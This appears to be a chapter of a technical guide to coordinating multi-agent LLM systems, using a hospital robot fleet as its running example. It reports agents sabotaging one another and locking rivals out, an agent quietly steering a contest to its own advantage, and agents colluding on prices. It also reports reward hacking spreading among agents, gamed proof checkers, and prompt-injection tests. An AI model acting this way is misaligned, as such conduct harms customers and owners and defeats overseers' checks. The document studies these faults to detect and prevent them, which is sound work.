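Some shared resources shrink if agents use them too heavily. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of a model each managed an electricity supply and could draw on a shared reserve at night. Each was told to keep its own supply running. They couldn't communicate or see one another's withdrawals, but they could reduce their demand or add surplus energy to the reserve.

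In tests, a small GPT model, a small Gemini model and Grok 4.3 all preserved the energy reserve when the group's demand was no higher than the reserve's fastest rate of renewal. All three drew too much when demand was 10% or 20% above that rate. At 20%, the reserve fell below the level at which it renews fastest within five to seven rounds, which left the same agents less energy later.

Conflicting interests don't fully explain this. The researchers calculated that purely selfish agents would have sustained the reserve if they valued each round 95% as much as the one before. The models acted as if future rounds were worth much less than that. Before building quotas or payments, a designer could try showing agents how much today's withdrawals will reduce their later gains.

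People seem to manage shared resources that regrow better than LLM agents do. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), groups of people sharing apples that regrew usually had some left at the end, while groups of LLM agents tended to use them all.

### Three agents and one backend

Agents can also obstruct one another deliberately. In an August 2026 experiment, Anthropic had three copies of a Claude model each convert the same Python backend (the server side of an application) to a different language. None of the copies knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model it tested.

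Whichever model they used, agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, cut off one another's access and disguised their own programs. Some episodes never settled. Anthropic classified the rest as ending by force if an agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if they all agreed on a resolution.

Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of episodes. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

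Agents can do harm before they agree to a truce, so a high truce rate does not mean that they did little. In some episodes, Mythos agents locked the other agents out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic notes that more capable models can also take forceful action more quickly. A team running a similar test should therefore record how the conflict ended, how long it lasted, and any damage done.

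Some truces also favoured one side. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to a contest between versions of the application in different programming languages. In one, the agent assigned Rust proposed an objective performance test that it expected Rust to win, but took care not to appear to be choosing the test for that reason. The other two agents eventually accepted Rust's victory and abandoned their own instructions.

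### Contradictory instructions from one owner

Anthropic does not say whether the three instructions came from one owner. If they did, the agents had no real conflict of interest. Their owner had made a mistake or changed its mind, and the agents should have stopped and asked which language it wanted. A contest between them couldn't reveal that, since the fastest version might be in a language that none of the owner's staff could maintain.

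If three firms with equal rights to the backend had given the instructions, asking one of them would have revealed only what that firm wanted. The firms would have needed an agreed way to decide. Giving just one agent permission to change the live backend would have prevented the fight in either case, but it wouldn't have settled which language to use.

Software can help agents tell the two cases apart by labeling every instruction with who gave it and who can overrule it. Suppose one hospital manager orders the docks to stay full and another orders one dock kept free for emergencies. If the same director can overrule both managers, the agents should pause and ask the director. If Red and Blue give incompatible orders and nobody has authority over both, the agents need a procedure that the firms have already accepted.

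### How a public board can keep prices high

Agents that cooperate with one another can still harm their customers. In another of Anthropic's August experiments, three to eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price and resold it, each trying to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel to communicate, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

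A simple calculation shows how a board can support collusion. Suppose three sellers buy at $10 and charge $15. They share the sales equally, so each earns an average of $1.67 per unit sold by the group. A seller that cuts its price to $14.99 takes all the sales and earns $4.99 per unit, but only until the others see the cut. If they respond by selling at cost from then on, nobody makes any further profit. Let δ be the value a seller places on profit in one round relative to the same profit in the round before. If all n sellers can see every price, they can sustain the high price when

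δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. A board that shows price cuts immediately makes the threat of retaliation more effective.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of information and group size using sellers that ran on the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
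| Two alike, both focused on long-term profit | 22% |
| Two, with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| Two, running on models of different sizes | 21% |
| Three alike | 36% |
| Four alike | 11% |
| Five alike | 3% |

Limiting one seller's data reduced the increase by about two-thirds, but giving one seller a smaller model made almost no difference. Adding sellers doesn't guarantee competition either, since Anthropic reports collusion among up to eight sellers in a game with different models and rules.

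The instructions matter too. In a test by Huang and colleagues, three sellers could send one another messages. Prices rose or stayed high in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the prompt also advised valuing long-term returns, and in three of five when it added a patient personality. Five runs per prompt are too few to measure these effects reliably.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that agents could keep prices high when they saw their rivals' past prices and set a new price every round. Agents moved towards competitive prices when they received summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing less often. Several features of the system changed at once, so this is weaker evidence about visibility than the comparison by Keppo and colleagues.

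The hospital should therefore publish dock bookings, because robots need them to avoid one another, but keep each firm's bids for deliveries private. An outside auditor could check the second price without showing the bids to rivals. Keppo and colleagues draw a similar lesson for competition law from the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which makes rent-setting software. The case targeted data sharing between competitors.

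### Payments, mediators and reputation compared

Suppose Red and Blue can hold docks for their next robots, as in the earlier example. Each firm earns 2 points if neither holds docks and 1 if both do. If only one does, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Holding docks earns a firm one more point whatever the other does, so both do it and earn 1 point each instead of 2.

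In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ways to encourage cooperation in this game and three others. They used six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and told each agent to maximise its own points. In the table, 0% is what the agents would earn if nobody cooperated, and 100% is what they would earn if everyone did.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
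| One game, no remedy | 7% |
| Changing partners, with a record of each partner's past games | 32% |
| The same, with records of those partners' partners too | 23% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that can act for the agents | 70% |
| Contracts with payments between agents | 80% |

A contract can make cooperation each firm's best choice, whatever the other does, by changing the points they earn. For example, a contract might require a firm that holds a dock to pay the other firm 2 points. If the other firm cooperates, holding a dock earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, less than the 2 points from cooperating. If the other firm holds a dock, cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2 points, more than the 1 point each firm gets when both hold docks.

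When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to the models that scored best, repetition, mediation and contracts all reached 99% or more. But these arrangements don't force agents to cooperate. If all the others refuse the contract and act selfishly, an agent may gain nothing by doing otherwise.

### Who must accept each remedy

Every remedy needs someone with the authority to apply it, and each gives the firms new ways to cheat.

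| Remedy | Who must accept its authority | How a firm can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Priority rule | Both firms, and whoever controls power to the docks | Label linen as urgent, or trade places with an ally |
| Arbiter | Both firms, before they know who will benefit | Argue for a criterion that favours it, or leave out evidence |
| Payments | Both firms, and a third party that can collect the money | Agree with the other firm to bid low, or provoke breaches that earn compensation |
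| Reputation | Everyone who might hire the firm later | Return under a new name, or behave well on small jobs and cheat on a large one |
| Referral to a human | The owners, and agents willing to stop while they wait | Stall when delay helps it, or phrase the question to suit itself |

Priority rules take little time or effort to apply, so they suit frequent decisions that the hospital can check, for example by comparing an "urgent" label with the laboratory's own request. But the hospital still needs to test any power to change the order.

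In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, three agents shared a processor that was cheap for only 20 hours. Each had to finish a six-hour stage and then a four-hour stage, and an agent that finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. When moving another agent was free, agents A and C tended to help each other finish and shut out B. Charging $80 for the move made such alliances temporary.

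At the experiment's prices, though, strict turn-taking would have used 18 cheap hours on three first stages, and no agent could then have afforded the second stage. When the alliance was free, it was unfair to B but completed two jobs, whereas only A finished when there was a fee. A hospital therefore has to decide how much output it would give up for fairness before it can judge a priority rule.

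An arbiter is better for disputes the rules don't cover. The firms should choose the arbiter and its criteria in advance, because once a dispute begins, each will argue for criteria that suit it, as the agent that proposed the Rust contest did. The hospital owns the docks but also wants low delivery fees, so the firms may prefer an outsider for disputes about money.

Payments have the best experimental support here, but the experiment assumed that the system would enforce the contracts. The hospital can enforce them by deducting penalties from the firms' fees. Payments can also get unpopular work done. Huang and colleagues asked three agents to divide three necessary steps, two of which paid a fifth as much per hour as the third. The agents failed to cover all three steps in each of three runs. The hospital could raise the fee for trips to a distant building until a firm accepts them.

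Reputation did poorly in *CoopEval*. Agents cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. A score on the board may therefore achieve little unless it has automatic consequences, such as more frequent checks. The score should be attached to the firm, because a firm can easily replace an agent with a bad record.

Agents should ask a human when one owner gives them contradictory instructions, or when a rare decision has serious consequences. Humans can't settle every booking, as the backlog of Waymo's confirmation requests showed. While agents wait, they need a safe default that favours neither firm, such as the fixed timetable. Otherwise, the firm that benefits from the delay has a reason to prolong the dispute.

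### Letting one firm try to cheat

Testing these rules requires an agent that tries to exploit them. The team can first run both firms' agents in a simulator with honest reports and bids, and record each firm's profit, the hospital's costs and the delays to urgent deliveries. It can then reward Red's agent only for Red's profit and let it send any report or bid that the software accepts. If Red earns more by lying, the team should change the rule or add a check. In a second-price auction for a single slot, false bids should not raise Red's profit, so a gain would suggest that the software has a fault or that the auction isn't as isolated as the team assumed.

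Next, both agents should try to exploit the system, first separately and then with a private channel between them. Two selfish agents may report ever lower battery levels or cooperate against the hospital. To detect collusion, the team should compare fees with the firms' costs, since steady fees could be competitive or collusive. The team should repeat the test without the channel and with less price information on the board.

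The attacks should go beyond false numbers. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market for agents, tests persuasion, fake credentials and prompt injection, and whether the order of offers affects which one an agent accepts. Red's agent could claim to speak for the hospital, or hide an instruction in a delivery note. One successful trick may affect more than one booking, because agents can learn to cheat from one another, as the next section explains.

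Finally, the team should give two agents contradictory orders from the same manager. They pass if they stop and ask before either changes anything the other relies on. They fail if one overrides the other or if they agree on a compromise the manager never approved.

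## Detecting faults in a running system and limiting their spread

A team of agents that passes every test before launch will still run into unforeseen faults. It needs to detect them early and stop them from spreading. How they spread depends on how the agents share information.

### One false report, two ways to travel

Suppose robot 7 has a faulty sensor and wrongly reports that lift B is out of order. If the robots share a board, all twenty may read the false entry within a minute and take a longer route. An engineer can correct the entry once, and every later reader will get the right information. Robots that have already planned a route will still follow it, so the board should record which robots read the entry and notify them of the correction.

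If the robots instead pass news to those they meet, only a few receive the false report at first. But each holds its own copy, and nobody has a list of which robots have one. Robot 12 might receive the correction at noon and get the old report again from robot 15 an hour later.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this kind of spread. In each round, an agent has a probability β of adopting a false claim from any one neighbour that holds it, and a probability δ of dropping a claim it already holds. If each agent reads k others, a claim that few agents hold will spread when

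k × β > δ

With k = 3, β = 10% and δ = 20%, the claim spreads because kβ is 30%, which is more than δ. It would die out if each robot listened to only one other, or if checks with the robots' own sensors raised δ above 30%. For LLM agents that all talked to one another, the best fit was β = 37% and δ = 2.5%. At those rates, a claim would spread even if each agent read only one other.

The researchers also tested six popular frameworks for agent teams by planting an outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of them, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in some teams with a reviewer. In two frameworks with a central agent, a claim planted with that agent reached every agent, while one planted with a worker reached only 10% and 16% of agents. A central agent can therefore stop a worker's mistake from spreading widely, but it will pass its own mistakes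 to the whole team. Agents tend to trust their instructions, so an ordinary mistake in a message would probably spread less than these planted claims.

When corrections came later, the team had also produced more contaminated work. It had produced an average of 1.0 rounds when the correction came at step 2, compared with 3.9 at step 6.

### What a checker adds

Suppose ten agents each complete one part of a job, and each makes an error 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one error reaches the result is

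1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

Now add a checker that catches 80% of errors and has them repaired correctly. Each part is then wrong only 1% of the time, and the chance falls to

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

The calculation fails if the agents share a model. Suppose the model has a blind spot that makes all ten agents err on the same 4% of jobs. Each agent also errs independently on about 1% of the other jobs, so its total error rate is still 5%. The checker uses the same model, so it misses the errors caused by the blind spot but still catches 80% of the others.

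| | Independent errors | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Some error, without a checker | 40% | 13.5% |
| Some error, with the checker | 9.6% | 6.0% |
| All ten parts wrong, with the checker | Almost never | 4% |
| Majority wrong when three agents answer the same question | 0.7% | 4.0% |

Fewer jobs contain an error in the second column because the agents' errors fall on the same jobs. But on those jobs the agents all give the same wrong answer, so none of them disagrees. A majority vote would reduce a 5% error rate to 0.7% if the errors were independent, but here it reduces the rate only to 4%.

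A checker can also reject good work. If it wrongly rejects 5% of correct parts, it will reject at least one part in about 40% of ten-part jobs that contain no errors, and each needless repair may introduce an error.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much models' errors overlap. If n checkers have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as this number of independent checkers:

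n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

GPT, Claude and Grok models, from three different companies, each picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only about 1.4 independent checkers. Adding weaker models can add independent information without improving the decision. A group of eleven strong and weak models was worth 3.8 independent checkers, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone.

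*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges on a language test. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The correct answers came from majority votes among 100 people, and some questions were ambiguous, so a few of these errors may be reasonable readings.

A model is an especially poor judge of its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that, on questions about medical images, models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even without knowing who had written them. A check that works differently is therefore safer than a second opinion from a similar model. For example, a dock's sensor can confirm that a robot has left, and a program can run the code an agent has written.

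### How cheating spreads

The errors described so far are unintentional, but agents can also copy one another's shortcuts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, with designs and analyses fixed in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code just to pass the test and to report any task they could not complete.

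Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions stating that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. Once agents could see a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% of them cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Most of these agents used GPT-5.6 Luna. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two small open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted.

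Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours, with no label showing whether it had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% of agents over three rounds. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. If the 2% includes those agents, part of the gap comes from the difference between problems, not from neighbours. The experiments that changed only what agents saw are stronger evidence that exposure causes cheating.

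Several attempts to stop the spread had very different effects:

| Measure | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| A line in the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| An honest agent's note in the record | 96% | 93% |
| An honest agent's warning in the team chat, before any acceptance | 64% | 21% |
| Warnings from honest agents in the networks, after three rounds | 30% | 12% |

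Warnings were less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did so if the system had already accepted it. Rejecting cheats was not enough on its own to stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case in a research project, where agents trying to prove mathematical conjectures shared a library of accepted proofs. One agent found a way to make the automatic checker accept false proofs. The platform added these to the library, where other agents looked for good techniques, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

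Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. Keeping rejected work out of the shared record might also help, but the experiments did not test this. In the hospital, the board could mark a blood sample as delivered only after a nurse scans it. If the board relied on the robot's position instead, a robot could get credit for a delivery by stopping at the ward door, and other robots that learn from completed deliveries might copy it.

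### Signals to watch

Engineers can detect many coordination faults from a few measurements, compared with their usual values at the same time of day.

| Signal | What a rise may mean | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent waiting for locks | A holder has crashed, or too many agents need one lock | Check the holder; end its lease or split the lock |
| Share of writes rejected | Agents are competing for the same entries or using old copies | Make agents reread, then give busy entries one owner |
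| Age of entries when agents read them | A robot or sensor has stopped reporting | Mark the entry as unknown and request a new reading |
| Forecast error | Conditions have changed, or robots are reacting to the forecast | Check the data's age, then withdraw the forecast if the error persists |
| Concentration of choices | Agents are following the same forecast, rule or habit | Add random delays or assign choices |
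| Spread between runs | Small early differences are changing the outcome | Find where a good run and a bad run first differ |
| Messages per finished task | Agents are repeating themselves or can't agree | Limit the rounds and give one agent the decision |

The sum of the squares of each dock's share of the robots' choices measures how concentrated those choices are. It is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 when the hospital's four docks are equally popular, and 1 when every robot chooses the same dock. If 14 of the twenty robots choose one dock and two choose each of the others, the sum is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. Dividing 1 by 0.52 gives about 1.9, which means the choices are as concentrated as if they were spread evenly over only 1.9 docks.

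A high message count is a warning sign, but it doesn't identify the fault. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) cites a study in which failed runs on planning tasks needed an average of 9.4 decisions about which agent should act next, compared with 7.3 for successful runs. This may be because harder tasks need more decisions and also fail more often. A drop in a metric can also be a warning sign. For example, lock waiting times fall to zero if agents stop using the lock, as some of Cursor's agents did.

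Alarms also need limits that keep false alarms infrequent. If the hospital checks seven signals every hour, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, engineers will get about 1.7 false alarms a day. Requiring the same signal to exceed its limit two hours in a row would reduce this to about one every 60 days if false alarms are independent from hour to hour, but it would delay real alarms by an hour.

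None of these signals shows whether finished work is correct. *MAESTRO* (2026), which tests groups of LLM agents, found that runs with wrong results often finish without an error message. A person or an independent test should therefore check a random sample of results. If a fault spoils 10% of results, a sample of 20 will include at least one bad result 88% of the time.

### Classifying failures and finding where they began

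When a check finds a bad result, a common starting point for diagnosing it is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. Six experts studied records from seven systems of LLM agents and refined their definitions of failure types until they applied them consistently. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reports their agreement as a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Cemri and colleagues also built a language-model tool to apply the labels on a larger scale.

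MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups. The first covers problems with the specification, such as an agent disobeying its task. The second covers misalignment between agents, such as one ignoring another's input. The third covers verification problems, such as approving a wrong result. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) attributes 42% of failures to the first group, 37% to the second and 21% to the third.

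Later work showed that a label may describe a symptom without identifying its origin. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced each of 95 failed runs back to the earliest error that led to the failure. The median error came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in most of those no agent acted on it. A language model did the tracing, so the exact figures are uncertain.

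Some MAST failures also occur in successful runs. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), incorrect verification was the failure mode that best separated failures from successes. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

People also agree less in other settings than MAST's 0.88 suggests. In *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three annotators chose among four categories derived from MAST, and their agreement was 0.62 on a related scale. Teams should therefore keep the evidence for each label along with the label.

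MAST was also built from agents working on shared tasks. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) added problems for agents with different owners, such as leaking private information and filing records that disagree. Their list of 20 failure modes comes from more than 2,500 runs. They found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. In one dispute, two agents reached a settlement that passed all ten outcome checks, although one agent had disclosed information its owner wanted kept private.

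*When Errors Become Narratives* describes failures in a working system that triggered no alarm and were discovered hours or even months later. To trace such a failure, the hospital would need to keep a record of each entry's author, time and readers for at least that long.

### Forcing awkward orderings

Some faults, such as the lost booking described earlier, appear only when agents act in an unlucky order. The two robots' reads and writes can occur in six orders, four of which lose a booking. Yet if each robot books once at a random moment in an hour and takes two seconds to do so, their bookings overlap only about once in 900 hours. Engineers can force the overlap with a test program that controls when each robot acts:

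1. Let robot 7 read that dock 3 is free, and pause it.
2. Let robot 12 read the entry, book the dock and finish.
3. Release robot 7, which now tries to write its booking.
4. Check that the board refuses the booking and that robot 7 chooses another slot.

Testing every order of steps soon becomes impractical. Two agents with ten steps each have 184,756 orders, and three have about 5.5 trillion. But if one of two agents runs without a break and the other pauses at most once, there are only 20 orders, and at least one of them produces the lost booking. Engineers can then add pauses around steps where agents use the same entry and at least one of them changes it.

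The same method can test other awkward events. The program can let a lease expire while its holder is still working, deliver a message twice, or correct an entry just after an agent has read it. After each test, the result should be one the agents could have produced by working one at a time.

LLM agents complicate these tests because they may behave differently each time. Luan and colleagues built a system that records replies from models and tools, replays them up to a chosen point, and then lets the agents continue live. Across 536 failed runs, replaying reproduced the original failure 81% of the time, compared with 68% when the run was started again from scratch. An ordering test can use recorded replies until the order changes. After that it needs live replies, because an agent that reads different data may make a different choice. Each ordering therefore needs to be run several times.

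### Fallbacks and what they sacrifice

A fallback should keep essential work going while engineers look for the fault. Each way of coordinating needs its own.

| What fails | Fallback | What the hospital gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The holder of a lock goes silent | The lease expires | A slow but healthy robot may lose its place |
| The board accepts conflicting bookings | Read-only mode | New bookings and changes for urgent deliveries |
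| The dispatcher or forecast fails | Fixed partition, with five robots to each dock | The use of free slots at other docks |
| A false claim or a cheat spreads among peers | Isolate the affected agents and restart them without their memories | Useful experience, and the agents' work while they are offline |
| Two owners' agents can't agree | A human decision | Speed |

In read-only mode, robots can still follow confirmed bookings. If the board holds bookings for the next three hours, charging can continue for that long, but nobody can move a robot with an urgent sample to an earlier slot. If the repair takes longer, the fleet can switch to the fixed partition. Before making the board read-only, engineers should check the existing bookings for errors, since read-only mode preserves them.

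A person can make only a limited number of decisions an hour, as Waymo's backlog showed. Someone who needs two minutes for each decision can make 30 an hour. If twenty robots each ask three questions an hour, the queue grows by 30 every hour.

Clearing an agent's memory can stop it from repeating bad behavior. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, close to the 32% for agents that had never seen the cheat. But a restart won't fix a bad plan. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring an agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have repeated.

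The fleet also has to change modes together. If eleven robots switch to the fixed partition while nine still follow their bookings, two robots may each have a valid claim to the same dock. To prevent this, the hospital can number its modes and have each dock withhold power from a robot using an old number. If the network fails, robots and docks can all switch modes after losing contact for the same set time.

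Returning to normal too soon could make the system switch back and forth. The hospital could wait until the signals have been normal for an hour, then reopen one dock to bookings while the other three keep their fixed groups.
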